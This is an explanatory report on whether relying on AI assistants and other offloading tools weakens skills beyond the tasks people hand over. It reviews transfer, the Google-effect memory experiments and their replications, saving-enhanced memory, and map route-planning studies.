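# Does relying on AI assistants weaken skills beyond the tasks people hand over?

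## What would it mean for offloading to erode skills beyond the task?

Cognitive offloading means using something outside the head, such as a shopping list, a calculator, satellite navigation or an AI assistant, to reduce the mental work a task demands. People have worried that many of these tools would make users lose the ability the tool replaced, and sometimes that users would become duller in general. "Is Google Making Us Stupid?", Nicholas Carr's 2008 article in *The Atlantic*, is the best-known statement of the larger worry. Chatbots built on large language models, AI systems that learn from huge amounts of human text, have revived it.

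A project manager might have an AI assistant write all her work emails for a year, typing a line about what she wants and sending whatever comes back. Most obviously, she may get worse at writing emails herself, for example at finding the right tone for an annoyed client. But she may also get worse at writing reports, although she still writes those herself. She may find it harder to organize an argument, on paper or in a meeting, or to hold as many things in mind at once. Or her abilities may be unchanged, but she may have lost patience with anything hard.

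### Four places where a loss could appear

Email writing is the manager's delegated skill, the skill she would need to do the task without help. Report writing and ordering arguments are adjacent skills, which she never handed over but which share knowledge or mental steps with email writing. Attention and working memory, the capacity to keep a few things in mind while using them, are basic cognitive abilities. Her patience with hard work is a thinking disposition, a willingness to make an effort, persist and check.

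This report takes its distinction between skills and basic abilities from *Is AI making us stupid?*, a short article by four psychologists (Cash, Kelly and colleagues, 2026). They define a skill as a learned behaviour that serves a particular task, such as doing arithmetic or flying an airplane, and a basic ability as a general capacity that many skills draw on. They expect offloading to damage skills but suspect that the damage may stop there, partly because basic abilities have proved hard to change by training. They list the effect on thinking dispositions as an open question.

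"Adjacent" is the loosest of these terms, because skills can share a lot or a little. In the early twentieth century, the psychologist Edward Thorndike had students practise estimating the areas of rectangles. They improved at rectangles but not at other shapes, and he concluded that practice at one task improves another only as far as the two have elements in common. Psychologists call it near transfer when the tasks share many elements and far transfer when they share few. But *Do "Brain Training" Programs Work?* (Simons et al., 2016) concedes that there is no settled way to count the elements, so judgements of distance remain partly subjective. Writing a report to a client is plainly close to writing the same client an email, while giving a speech at a planning meeting is further off, though nobody can say by how much.

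Spillover is any effect that offloading one task has on a person's performance in another task they did not offload. It can be good. If the manager spends the hour she saves each day on her reports, the reports may improve.

### What counts as offloading

The standard definition of offloading, from *Cognitive Offloading* (Risko and Gilbert, 2016), is the "use of physical action to alter the information processing requirements of a task" to make the task less demanding. The paper's examples are tilting one's head to look at a rotated picture and setting a phone reminder for an appointment. Typing a request to a chatbot is also a physical action, and it removes far more of the work than tilting one's head does.

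How much practice offloading removes depends on the request. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) treats the amount of help a learner asks for as an offloading decision, because someone who asks for a hint still has most of the problem to solve, while someone who asks for the full solution has almost none of it. If the manager wrote her own draft and asked only whether it sounded rude, she would offload a small part of the job and keep most of the practice.

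A related idea is transactive memory, which the psychologist Daniel Wegner and his colleagues developed in the mid-1980s to describe how couples and groups share the work of remembering. Each person stores some things in detail and, for the rest, remembers only who knows them. For example, one partner may not know where the candles are but know that the other does, which is enough in a blackout. An assistant that keeps the whole history of a project could take the partner's place.

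Wegner, Erber and Raymond (1991), in *Transactive Memory in Close Relationships*, tested the idea on 59 dating couples. Some people studied 64 items with their own partner and others with a stranger, and then each person wrote down alone what they could recall. Together, couples remembered about 31 items and pairs of strangers about 28. The experimenters told other pairs which categories each person should remember. Among these pairs, strangers recalled about 30 items but couples only about 24, probably because the assigned categories conflicted with how the couples already divided up remembering.

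### Losing a skill, never learning it, and performing badly

Those couples did much worse under the imposed plan, even though nobody's memory had decayed over one afternoon. Research on offloading constantly has trouble telling a drop in performance from a loss of ability, because tests can record only performance.

*Learning Versus Performance* (Soderstrom and Bjork, 2015) defines learning as relatively lasting changes in what someone can do, and performance as the fluctuating behaviour observed during practice or just after it. Learning can occur without any improvement in performance. In a classic experiment from 1930, rats that found no food in a maze for ten days made as many errors as rats that never got any. When they began finding food on day 11, their errors dropped almost at once to the level of rats that had been fed all along, because they had been learning the maze during the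 days without food.

The same gap can appear when a tool is taken away. In *Get the unbalance right* (Florean, Stragà and colleagues, 2026), people planned routes on paper maps. Those who had practised marking up the maps with a pen later took about 70 seconds longer per map when they had to plan without one. Those who had practised without a pen were only about 30 seconds faster when they got one. The researchers attribute this to a clash of strategies. Marks on the map let people see a good route more or less at a glance, and without marks they had to build the route piece by piece in working memory while the old approach interfered. Using a pen on six maps is unlikely to have destroyed anyone's ability to plan a route.

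Even when someone's ability really is lower, they may have lost the skill or never developed it. The manager wrote her own emails for years before using an assistant, so if she can no longer write a good one, she has lost a skill. A graduate who has used an assistant since he started work may never have had it. Macnamara, Berber and colleagues (2024), in *Does using artificial intelligence assistance accelerate skill decay and hinder skill development*, illustrate the difference with an experienced radiologist who becomes less skilled at reading images and a trainee who never becomes skilled at it. They suggest that both may fail to notice because their finished work is as good as ever. In medicine, losing a skill is called "deskilling" and never developing it is called "never-skilling", terms that *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* (2026) traces to Berzin and Topol.

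The distinction also applies to spillover. If writing emails is one way people learn to order an argument, the graduate could fail to learn that too, even though none of his abilities has declined.

### The test that would show spillover

Call the offloaded task A and some other task B. Here A is writing work emails, and B might be putting the jumbled points of an argument into a sensible order. A good experiment would start with several hundred office workers who still write their own emails. All of them take a test on A and on B without help. A coin toss then decides who has an assistant write every email for three months and who carries on as before. Nobody in either group may use an assistant for B. Afterwards everyone spends two weeks with no assistant and no emails to write (a holiday would do), and then takes a second unaided test on both tasks, with new questions. The result to look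 for is

spillover = (change on B in the assistant group) − (change on B in the control group).

The coin toss makes the two groups alike on average, even in ways nobody thought to measure. Comparison with the control group accounts for everything else that happens in three months, including that people tend to do better on a test the second time. The delay helps distinguish a lasting change from difficulty adjusting in the first hour without the tool.

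A pretest shows whether people lost a skill or failed to gain one, and it lets researchers exclude low-skilled participants before AI help can affect their scores. In the first experiment in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026), some participants had an AI assistant for twelve fraction problems, then everyone was tested on three more without it. The analysis excluded anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first twelve, but people with the assistant could meet that threshold by copying its answers. After this rule and an attention check, 185 of 191 people remained in the AI group and only 120 of 163 in the control group, so the control group had probably lost more of its weakest members. The researchers recognized the problem and used a separate pretest in their second experiment. That experiment is still not ideal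 for studying spillover, because the session lasted about 15 minutes, the test came right after the assisted problems, and it used the same kind of problem that people had just offloaded.

Trattner (2026), in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, proposes a protocol much nearer the ideal for studying people who use AI to check whether claims are true. It has a baseline test, random assignment, and a delayed test, after perhaps 7 to 14 days, on claims that are new to everyone. One control group practises checking claims without AI, and another spends the time on something unrelated. Trattner shows why both groups matter with a hypothetical case in which later accuracy is 70% after practice with AI, 70% after practice without it and 60% after no practice. Practice with AI would then have taught people something, but no more than ordinary practice. The email experiment could also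 use a third group, people who neither write emails nor delegate them for three months. If they get worse at B by as much as the assistant's users do, the harm comes from lack of practice, and the assistant does not add to it.

Most of these requirements have been proposed before. According to The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, Simons and colleagues said brain-training studies should have baseline tests, random allocation, active control groups and a design registered in advance.

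### An invented example

The scores below are invented group averages out of 100. They show two possible results of the email experiment.

| | Emails, before | Emails, after | Ordering an argument, before | Ordering an argument, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control group (same in both cases) | 70 | 72 | 65 | 66 |
| Assistant group, if the loss stays with emails | 70 | 61 | 65 | 66 |
| Assistant group, if the loss spreads | 70 | 61 | 65 | 58 |

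In both cases, the assistant group drops 9 points on emails while the control group gains 2, a difference of 11 points. On ordering an argument, both groups gain 1 point in the first case, so the spillover is zero. In the second case, the assistant group drops 7 points while the control group gains 1, so the spillover is minus 8 points.

A researcher who tested only emails would see the same four numbers both times and could not tell the cases apart. Even a 30-point drop in email scores would not show whether people had also become worse at ordering arguments. Yet when an experiment finds that people are worse at the task they offloaded, the result is often taken as evidence that they are getting worse at thinking.

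The zero in the first case also needs care because, as Trattner points out, failing to find a difference does not show that there is none. If the margin of error on B ran from minus 10 to plus 10, the experiment would be compatible with both cases. To claim that the loss was limited to emails, the researchers would have to say in advance how small a difference counts as negligible and test enough people to rule out anything larger.

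Even a real drop of 8 points on B would not show which level had declined. People might have become worse at ordering arguments. Their working memory might have shrunk, which would hurt them on this task and many others. Or they might simply have given up sooner. So the experiment also needs a plain working-memory test and some measure of effort. Without the measure of effort, a loss of patience would look like a loss of ability, because someone who has stopped trying does badly on every test, including the one for working memory. To measure effort, Liu and colleagues gave participants a "skip" button, told them that wrong answers carried no penalty, and took skipping as a sign of unwillingness. The sign is imperfect, since people also skip what they cannot do.

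### Why comparing heavy and light users doesn't settle it

An experiment like this takes longer and costs more than a survey. *Designing Against Deskilling* describes the existing work on offloading to AI assistants as largely theoretical or correlational. In the correlational studies, researchers measured how much people use AI and how well they think, then checked whether people who used it more tended to think better or worse.

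A survey might find that heavy users of email assistants score 8 points below light users at ordering an argument. Relying on the assistant may have weakened the skill. But people who have always found it hard to order an argument also have more reason to use an assistant. Or a third factor may explain both, such as a busy job that leaves people tired and leads them to delegate whatever they can.

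There is some evidence for the second possibility. Ball and colleagues (2022), in *Individual Differences in Working Memory Capacity Predict Benefits to Memory from Intention Offloading*, found that people with lower working memory chose to offload more often when they had the option. Confidence also matters. *Intention offloading*, a paper on why people set reminders, cites earlier experiments in which people who trusted their memory less set more reminders, regardless of how good their memory was. A survey that asks people to rate their own thinking could therefore find a link with AI use even if AI use were unrelated to their actual ability.

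Experiments can have the same weakness when they let people choose whether to use AI. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), participants solved logic puzzles alone, then with AI help if they asked for it, then alone again. In the last phase, those who had asked for help got 3.42 items right per minute, compared with 3.86 for those who had not. That gap alone could mean that help held people back or that weaker solvers asked for it. Scores from the first phase let the researchers model starting ability separately from later change. A one-off survey has no such earlier scores, so *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) concludes that surveys linking heavier AI use to weaker critical thinking do not establish that anyone's skills have declined.

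## Do people remember less when a computer will remember for them?

Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing what people offload. The best-known experiments of this kind are about memory. In 2011 the psychologists Betsy Sparrow, Jenny Liu and Daniel Wegner published *Google Effects on Memory* in *Science*. They proposed that people use the internet for transactive memory, relying on it to store information much as couples rely on each other. If so, people should remember less of what they expect to be able to look up, a proposed tendency that psychologists call the Google effect.

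The paper became famous. Hesselmann (2020), in *No conclusive evidence that difficult general knowledge questions cause a “Google Stroop effect”*, counted 1,296 citations and noted that a European Union publication on harmful internet use mentions it. The paper contains four experiments, which support different claims, and later research has supported some more than others.

### The four experiments

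The first experiment tested whether hard questions make people think of computers. Harvard students answered 16 trivia questions that were either easy or hard. One of the hard questions was whether Benjamin Franklin gave piano lessons. Words then appeared on a screen in red or blue, and the students pressed a key to report the colour while remembering a six-digit number. Some words were about computers, such as "Google", "browser" and "modem", and the rest were unrelated, such as "hammer" and "Nike". Every student did this once after easy questions and once after hard ones.

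The task is a variant of the Stroop test. People can't help reading a word even when they only need its colour, and a word about something already on their minds should slow them down more. The students took 44 milliseconds longer over computer words than over other words after easy questions, and 121 milliseconds longer after hard ones. Sparrow and her colleagues concluded that not knowing an answer makes people think of looking it up.

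In the second experiment, 60 students read 40 trivia statements and typed each one into a computer. Half believed the computer would save what they typed, and half believed it would erase it. The experimenters also told half of each group to try to remember the statements. Then everyone wrote down as many as they could. Students who expected the computer to erase the statements remembered more than those who expected it to save them, and the instruction to remember made no significant difference. Bohannon (2011), reporting on the work for *Science*, compared this better memory to an emergency backup.

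The last two experiments used 62 students at Columbia University. In the third, students again typed statements into a computer, and after each one they saw a message that it had been erased, saved, or saved in a particular folder. Later they read the statements again, some slightly altered, and judged whether each was exactly as they had first seen it. They were right about 93% of the erased statements, 88% of the saved ones and 85% of those saved in a named folder. The loss was modest, at least when people only had to recognize a statement and not produce it.

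In the fourth experiment, students believed that the computer was saving each statement in one of six folders with labels such as "Facts" or "Items". They recalled 23% of the statements but named the right folder for 49%. This seems similar to how a partner can know whom to ask about the candles without knowing the answer.

The two scores are hard to compare, though. Students had to write down the statements from memory without any prompts. For the folders, the experimenters reminded them what each statement was about, and there were only six labels to choose from. Someone who remembered nothing about the folders could still get about 17% right by guessing.

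Nagam (2023), in *Internet use, users, and cognition*, objected to the uneven help and gave 22 middle-school pupils a reminder for both kinds of question. For instance, he asked them for "the statement about lightning" and for the folder where the computer had saved it. They recalled 31% of the statements and 35% of the locations, not a significant difference. But they recalled about 45% of the statements when he asked for the statement first, and only about 16% when he asked for the folder first. The study had few pupils and only five statements in each order, so some of that gap may come from a few statements being easier than others. Still, much of the original finding that people remember "where" better than "what" may be due to how the experimenters asked the questions.

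### The first experiment fails to replicate

*Evaluating the replicability of social science experiments in Nature and Science* (Camerer, Dreber and colleagues, 2018) reports attempts to repeat 21 experiments from the two journals. When a paper contained several experiments, the team normally repeated the first one with a significant result. For the Google paper, this was the colour-naming task. The team found no significant effect with 104 people, nor after recruiting more and analysing all 234 together.

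The original effect, expressed as a correlation, was 0.37. In the replication, it was 0.11 with the first 104 people and 0.05 with all 234. The full sample had about an 81% chance of detecting an effect half as large as the original. Thirteen of the 21 experiments did replicate. Before the results were known, researchers betting on the outcomes gave the Google experiment a 51% chance of replicating.

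The replication also used a fairly lenient test. It checked only whether people were slower on computer words than on other words after hard questions, not whether the slowdown was larger than after easy ones. People might be slower on computer words for reasons unrelated to the questions' difficulty, such as some of the words being rarer. Even with this lenient test, the difference did not appear reliably.

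Sparrow objected that the replication differed from her experiment. The replication team had asked the original authors for their materials, got no reply, and rebuilt the task from the published description. After the results came out, Sparrow explained that her students had memorized a new six-digit number before every word, while people in the replication memorized one number for a whole block of words. Her students also saw each word only once per block, and people in the replication saw it twice. She thought the repetition mattered because it might lead people to actively suppress thoughts of the words.

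Her third objection was that the words were out of date. She had run the experiment in 2006, and her full list included AltaVista, Lycos and Netscape. For a new study, she would have tested the words beforehand and used mainly words about phones.

Camerer and colleagues could partly answer her, because the result stayed the same when they analysed only the first 24 words, the number her students had seen in each block. They thought it implausible that the different use of the six-digit numbers explained the failure, but could not rule it out.

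Hesselmann then designed a replication to address Sparrow's objections. His participants in Germany memorized a new number before every word and never saw a word twice. He made a new list of words, such as "WhatsApp", "smartphone" and "hotspot", and had 31 other people rate how strongly each one made them think of the internet. Many of the 117 people he tested were relatives and friends of the student experimenters, whereas the original participants were undergraduates, so he limited the main analysis to the 89 who were no older than 44. He had not planned this cut-off in advance.

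The average response times in the two studies, in milliseconds, were as follows.

| | Other words | Internet words | Extra time for internet words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparrow, Liu and Wegner, after easy questions | 559 | 603 | 44 |
| Sparrow, Liu and Wegner, after hard questions | 591 | 712 | 121 |
| Hesselmann, after easy questions | 830 | 901 | 71 |
| Hesselmann, after hard questions | 825 | 821 | −4 |

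If hard questions bring the internet to mind, the extra time should grow after hard questions. In Hesselmann's data it shrank, though not significantly. He calculated that the data were about five times more likely if there was no effect than if there was one. That ratio was about nine with all 117 people included, and again about five for the 57 people who said they would normally look up a hard question online.

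This study still differed from the original in some ways. The questions and words were in German, and people got 60% of the hard questions right, compared with 47% in the original, so they may have been somewhat less stumped. Response times also varied a great deal, and Hesselmann himself did not consider the matter settled. But the reviewers thought the design came close to the original, and one called it "near-identical" (PeerJ, *Review History*, 2020). Shaw (2022), in *No evidence for priming computer terms and question difficulty*, also failed to find the effect.

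There are also reasons to doubt the original result. The main text of the 2011 paper makes the crucial comparison between easy and hard questions with just four words, Google and Yahoo against Target and Nike, and doesn't explain why these were chosen. Hesselmann points out that each student saw each of these words only once per block, so one slow key press could noticeably change a student's score. If the researchers picked the four words after seeing the data, they could easily have picked out noise. The number of participants is also unclear. The paper's supplement gives 46, which the researchers first confirmed, but they later said it was 69. The reported statistics don't quite fit either number.

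The replications failed to support the claim that hard questions automatically bring the internet to mind. Neither tested whether people have worse memory for what they expect a computer to save. This is easy to miss in FORRT's public database entry, *Google Effects on Memory*, which lists one failed replication of the paper without mentioning the paper's three other experiments. Even if the first result had held up, it would have shown only what people think of when they are stuck, not how well they remember.

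### Do people forget what they save?

The recall claim has held up better, but only for people who had seen the computer save information reliably. Schooler and Storm (2021) first gave people a practice round. For some, the computer saved information reliably. The practice included a quiz in which people could consult the trivia they had saved, according to The Hechinger Report, an education news outlet. For others, saving was unreliable. Only the people who had seen saving work remembered saved information less well than deleted information. A second experiment, using ten topics of trivia, found the same loss in people who had seen saving work.

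Trust plausibly matters, because someone who suspects that a file will disappear has a good reason to learn what is in it. But the original recall experiment had no practice round, and McGill Office for Science and Society's *Digital Amnesia Has Been Exaggerated* asks why people should have needed one ten years later. Perhaps the earlier students assumed that computers save things properly. Or perhaps the effect is weaker than it first seemed and appears only when experimenters emphasize the computer's reliability. We can't tell from these two experiments which explanation is right.

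Nagam also ran a version of the recall experiment, in which 20 pupils read 30 statements labelled "Will Be Saved" or "Will Be Erased". Pupils he had told to remember the statements recalled 15% of the saved ones and 24% of the erased ones, while the other pupils recalled 13% and 26%. These differences are in the same direction as in the original experiment, but they are weak evidence. Nagam used one-sided tests, which count only a difference in the expected direction, and neither result would have reached the usual threshold for statistical significance in a two-sided test.

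### Why they remember less

Sparrow's students did not choose which statements the computer would save. When people do choose, the items they save may differ from the rest, which makes any memory loss harder to explain. In the experiments in *A role for metamemory in cognitive offloading*, people studied word pairs and could save some of them to get hints later. When tested without hints, they recalled fewer saved pairs than unsaved ones. They might have put less effort into learning the saved pairs, or saved the hardest ones, which they would have recalled worse anyway. The researchers could not tell these explanations apart. When hints were available, people did about equally well on saved and unsaved pairs, so the hints made up for the weaker recall.

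If the experimenter decides what to save, people cannot be saving the hardest items, and reduced effort becomes a more natural explanation. Megan Kelly and Evan Risko tested this explanation in *Study effort and the memory cost of external store availability* (2022). In experiments of this type, people study a list of words they expect to have during the test, then unexpectedly have to take the test without it. Kelly and Risko found evidence that people remember less partly because they put less effort into studying a list they expect to keep.

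Sandra Grinschgl, Frank Papenmeier and Hauke Meyerhoff found a similar result in *Consequences of cognitive offloading* (2021), which reports three experiments with 172 people each. Participants copied a pattern on a screen. They could keep looking back at the original, which is a form of offloading, or hold more of it in memory. When the researchers made looking back harder, people did it less. They performed worse at copying but remembered the patterns better in a surprise test afterwards.

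In the second experiment, offloading was linked to worse memory even when people knew a test was coming. In the third, the researchers made some people offload as much as possible, and those who knew about the test avoided almost all of the usual loss. So people can rely heavily on a tool and still learn the material if they set out to learn it.

This seems to conflict with Sparrow's second experiment and with Nagam's results, where telling people to remember made little difference. One possible reason is that those participants were told to remember statements they believed they could look up later, while Grinschgl's participants knew that a memory test was coming and so had a clearer reason to learn. But the tasks differed in other ways too, and nobody has shown that this difference in motivation explains the conflicting results.

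Studies do not always find that saving material makes people remember it less well. *Specifying the mechanisms behind benefits of saving-enhanced memory* (2021) describes three experiments on how saving one set of material helps people learn the next. In the third, people also remembered verbal material less well when they had saved it.

### A meta-analysis of very different studies

A meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies, could in principle show how large the memory loss is. Gong and Yang (2024), in *Google effects on memory*, combined 35 comparisons from 22 articles with 30,889 participants in total. They report a moderate and statistically significant effect overall, but it is hard to know what the effect is on.

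They sorted the studies into five groups by type of measurement. One group, "cognitive load", includes Sparrow's paper but also a study of whether having a smartphone nearby interferes with working memory, and one of a smartphone programme meant to train older people's memory. Another includes research on whether students do better on reading exams on paper or on screen. A third concerns "cognitive self-esteem", roughly how good people think they are at thinking and remembering. People may become too sure of their own knowledge after an internet search, but that is a different problem from remembering less.

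The individual results are just as mixed. They range from −0.85 to 4.38 standard deviations, with positive numbers meaning a stronger Google effect. An effect of 4.38 would be extraordinary in psychology; the average height difference between men and women is less than half as large. Because the results vary this much and the studies measure such different things, the average is not a useful estimate of how much people forget when they save something.

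The averages for the separate groups are uncertain too. For the cognitive-load group, Gong and Yang estimate an effect of 0.73, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.22 to 1.24, which ranges from a small effect to a very large one. For the group they call "cognitive measurement", the interval includes zero.

Some of the paper's conclusions do not follow clearly from its analysis. For example, Gong and Yang conclude that North Americans are especially susceptible to the Google effect, but their figure for North America is negative, which in this kind of model would normally mean a weaker effect than in the comparison region. They also conclude that the effect is stronger on phones than on computers, but their reported analysis of what makes the effect larger or smaller does not include device type.

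They checked for publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish positive findings more readily than null results, by seeing whether a plot of the studies looked symmetrical. They did not include unpublished work and acknowledge that some bias may remain. The individual experiments are better evidence for the recall claim than this average is.

### Forgetting the items or losing the ability

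The popular name for this kind of forgetting, "digital amnesia", suggests that something is wrong with people's memories. According to the McGill Office for Science and Society, the term comes from Kaspersky Lab, a cybersecurity company that commissioned surveys asking people whether they used their phones as a form of memory and whether they had antivirus software. Many said they relied on their phones to remember things, but someone who doesn't know her friends' phone numbers may never have tried to learn them.

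In the recall experiments, people hand over the task of remembering what the computer saves. Spillover would mean that they also remember other things less well, including things that nobody saved. Sparrow's third experiment offers some evidence against an immediate effect of this kind. The students did worse on the saved statements, but in the same session they recognized 93% of the statements they believed the computer had erased.

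Comparing memory for saved and erased statements can't tell us what years of saving things might do. A student in 2011 had already used computers for much of her life. If this had weakened her memory in general, she might have done worse on both kinds of statement, and the comparison would not have revealed it. Detecting that would take a months-long experiment like the one on email assistants, and none of these studies was of that kind.

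The experiments also can't show that the internet has a special effect on memory. As The Psychologist pointed out in 2011, Sparrow's participants did not use the internet, and writing the statements in a notebook or telling them to a friend might have had the same result.

Forgetting particular facts could affect other skills even if memory itself stays as good as ever. For example, a project manager who lets an assistant keep a project's history may not remember what the client agreed to in March. If the client brings it up in a meeting, she can't use that fact in her argument, however good she is at arguing. This would count as spillover to an adjacent skill, but she could fix it by reading the notes beforehand. Reading them would not help if she had lost the ability to remember or to argue. The recall experiments tested people on isolated trivia and did not examine whether missing facts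 made them worse at anything else.

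## Does offloading one task change how people handle the next one?

Other laboratory studies test people on more than the material they offloaded. Participants first save something or use a tool, then do a second task, which may be the same task without the tool or one that has almost nothing in common with the first. Not all the after-effects are harmful.

### Saving one list to learn the next

A project manager with two client meetings in a row can write down the first client's requests or try to remember them during the second meeting. If writing them down helps her follow the second meeting, offloading has improved her performance on a task she did not offload.

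In *The Benefits of Saving on New Learning*, published in *Psychological Science* in 2015, Stone and Storm tested this idea in experiments with word lists. Twenty students opened a file of ten common nouns and studied it for 20 seconds. In half of the rounds they saved the file, knowing they could study it again before being tested on it, and in the other half they closed it without saving. They then studied a second list, counted backwards in threes for 20 seconds, and said aloud as many words from the second list as they could remember.

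In one further experiment, the researchers secretly locked the folder for half of the 48 students, so these students got an error message whenever they tried to reopen a saved file. In another, half of the 40 students had a first list of only two words.

| First list | Second list recalled after saving the first | Second list recalled after not saving it |
|---|---|---|
| Ten words | 43% | 33% |
| Eight words, saved files open | 39% | 30% |
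| Eight words, saved files do not open | 35% | 35% |
| Eight words (third experiment) | 44% | 30% |
| Two words (third experiment) | 48% | 49% |

The usual explanation is that saving a list frees mental capacity. Someone who will have to recall a list later keeps part of her attention on it while she studies the next one. If she has saved it, she can stop thinking about it. This would explain why the benefit disappeared in two cases. Students whose saved files would not open still had to keep the first list in mind, and a list of two words takes up so little attention that saving it freed hardly any.

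The third experiment also suggests a limit to the benefit. Students who saved eight words recalled 44% of the next list, a little less than students recalled when they had only two words to keep in mind. So saving seems to have removed a burden, but it did not make memory better than it normally is when there is little else to remember.

Saving may also work as a kind of permission to forget. Runge, Frings and colleagues (2021), in *Electrophysiological correlates of saving-enhanced memory*, compare saving to experiments in which people study a list and are then told to forget it. They usually remember less of that list and more of the next one. They may study the new list more attentively, or the old words may interfere less with the new ones.

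In two online experiments reported in *An investigation of the saving-enhanced memory effect*, Tsai and colleagues (2023) found a benefit from saving only when people saved the first list and were tested on the second list before the first. When people could choose which list to save, they preferred the first only if they would be tested on it last, so they seem to have had some sense of what was worth offloading.

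### From word lists to arithmetic

The second task in *Saving-enhanced performance* (Runge, Frings and Tempel, 2019) was much less like the first than another word list would be. After studying a word list that they either could or could not offload, people solved modular arithmetic problems, such as whether 7 ≡ 4 (mod 3) is true. To answer, you subtract 4 from 7 and check whether the result divides evenly by 3, which it does, so the statement is true. The problems have no words to remember, but people must hold numbers in mind while working with them.

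*A functional near-infrared spectroscopy study on the prefrontal correlates of cognitive offloading* (Geissler, Gauselmann and colleagues, 2023) reports that people solved slightly more problems when they had been able to offload a list by saving it. Across that study and a related one, they solved about 68% of the problems after saving the list and 64% after not saving it.

If this result is right, offloading one task can affect another that shares almost no content with it, through working memory, a basic cognitive ability. Saving the list left people with more working memory available for the next few minutes but did not increase their overall capacity. Storm has speculated that saving could also help people come up with new ideas and solve difficult problems, as the Association for Psychological Science reported in *Saving Old Information Can Boost Memory for New Information*, but his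 experiments with Stone tested only memory for words.

### How reliable is the benefit?

Several studies have repeated the memory result. *Specifying the mechanisms behind benefits of saving-enhanced memory*, for example, extended it from words to finger movements. But Runge and colleagues could not reproduce it in their 2021 study, even though three of the four researchers had worked on the arithmetic experiment. A journal had accepted their plan before they collected data, which makes it harder to leave out a disappointing result or choose a favourable analysis afterwards.

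The experiment included 52 people, enough for about an 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one in the 2019 study. On average, people recalled 4.93 of the ten words on the second list when they had saved the first list and 4.72 when they had not. The difference was in the expected direction but not statistically significant.

Because the researchers were also recording brain activity, they showed the words one at a time over 40 seconds. People in earlier experiments saw a whole list at once for 15 or 20 seconds, and the extra time may have changed how people studied. Runge and colleagues also acknowledge that earlier papers may have overestimated the effect, because journals prefer positive results. The original experiment had only 20 participants, so its 10-point difference was a rough estimate, with a 95% confidence interval of 3 to 17 points.

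The arithmetic result is weaker still. Geissler and colleagues had 26 people look up facts for an imitation office task while a sidebar collected what they found. The software then either saved or deleted the sidebar's contents, and people did modular arithmetic before returning to the facts. Saving made no difference to their arithmetic overall. In an unplanned analysis of only the first five problems, people answered faster after saving, in about 4.5 seconds rather than 5.2. This happened after the first of two rounds of fact-finding but not the second.

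Geissler and colleagues also used light sensors on the scalp to estimate brain activity. After saving, people had less activity in part of the right prefrontal cortex that helps hold information in working memory. The researchers take this as evidence that saving reduced the mental load. It may well have, but people mostly did no better afterward.

People take screenshots more often than they file lists of nouns in folders. *Digital amnesia* (Fabrizio, Lurie and Westerman, 2026) reports seven experiments in which students looked at pictures on their phones and took screenshots of some of them. In one, 63 students took screenshots of 16 pieces of art and then only looked at 16 more, while another 63 looked at all 32 without taking any screenshots. About 20 minutes later, everyone tried to pick out each piece from two similar ones.

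| | First 16 pieces recognized | Next 16 pieces recognized |
|---|---|---|
| Captured the first 16, viewed the rest | 56.0% | 68.9% |
| Viewed all 32 | 74.4% | 70.5% |

Taking screenshots lowered students' recognition of the captured pictures by 18 points. Students did no better on the next 16 pieces, as they should have if taking screenshots had freed up capacity. This is also one of the more direct tests of whether memory loss spreads to things people did not save, and students did not do noticeably worse on those 16 pieces either.

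Screenshots did not help with arithmetic either. In a separate experiment with 129 students, those who had taken screenshots solved about as many problems as those who had not. In another, 125 students had to recall pictures. Under lenient scoring, which gave credit for pictures assigned to the wrong set, those who had taken screenshots of the first set recalled slightly but significantly more of the second (18.7% against 15.6%). Under strict scoring, the difference was smaller (14.6% against 13.0%) and not significant.

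Fabrizio and colleagues did not set out to repeat the word-list experiments, and their different results have a plausible explanation. In the experiments that looked for benefits, their students did not know a memory test was coming. They had little reason to keep rehearsing the first set of pictures, so taking a screenshot spared them little effort. Stone and Storm's two-word lists fit the same pattern.

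People also need a reason to use any capacity they free. That may be why, in the pattern-copying experiments in *Consequences of cognitive offloading*, people who had to offload remembered more if they knew about the memory test. The paper suggests that these participants used the spare capacity to memorize. Even so, they did no better than people who chose how much to offload.

The evidence for the benefit is therefore mixed, and it seems to depend on people actively trying to remember something before they save it. How long the benefit lasts is also uncertain, but it is probably short-lived. In all these experiments, the second task came within minutes, and in Geissler's data any advantage was gone after a few arithmetic problems.

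### Using the tool again

Having just used a tool may also make people more inclined to use it again. Storm, Stone and Aaron Benjamin reported in 2017 that people who had looked up answers online were more likely to go online for later questions, even easy ones. In 2020, Chiara Scarampi and Sam Gilbert, who studies how people use reminders, similarly found that people offloaded more if they had previously had the chance to.

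In a route-planning experiment, Florean and colleagues identified four ways of marking up a map: marking where the route starts and ends, marking the places to visit, marking rules about the order of visits, and keeping track of the plan. When everyone could use a pen, people who had practised with one used an average of about 3.4 of these methods per map, compared with about 2.5 for people using a pen for the first time. The extra marks did not lead to better or faster routes.

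In an earlier study by the same researchers, people marked up both easy and hard maps, although using a pen improved their routes only on the hard ones. They were especially likely to mark up easy maps when they had just been working on hard ones.

This could be a habit, but people who practise with a pen also learn more ways of using it, and they may not find out which ones are useless. Besides recent use, the way people learned the material can affect whether they turn to a tool. Donet, Marshall and Serra (2025), in *The effect of learning strategies on offloading decisions in response recall*, taught students pairs of English and Dutch-like words. Some invented an association for each pair, and others retyped the pairs repeatedly. Both groups had to get every pair right once before the final test. During that test, students could click "Don't know" to see the answer on an imitation Google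 Translate page. Those who had invented associations did so less often, perhaps because they had more to go on when a word didn't come to mind at once.

In these studies, the later items were usually the same kind as the earlier ones, such as another question or another map, and the researchers followed people only within a session. People changed in how readily they used the tool, which is an effect on thinking dispositions. This does not show that they had become less able to manage without it. Still, a project manager who gets used to having an assistant write difficult emails might start using it for two-line replies as well, and would then lose practice she never meant to give up.

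### When the old strategy no longer works

Florean and colleagues mainly wanted to know what happens when people have to change methods. They gave 137 students maps, each with a start, a finish, eight places to visit, ten irrelevant places and two rules about the order of the visits. The students had to find the shortest route that followed the rules. About half practised on six maps with a pen. The rest practised without one, and some of them had to keep their hands flat on the table so that they could not trace routes with a finger. Everyone then did one set of maps under the same conditions as in practice and another set with the conditions reversed.

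The researchers predicted that losing the pen would hurt people more than getting it would help, because switching from spotting routes on a marked map to planning in one's head is harder than switching the other way. Planning times matched the prediction. They worsened by about 70 seconds per map when people lost the pen and improved by about 30 seconds when people got it.

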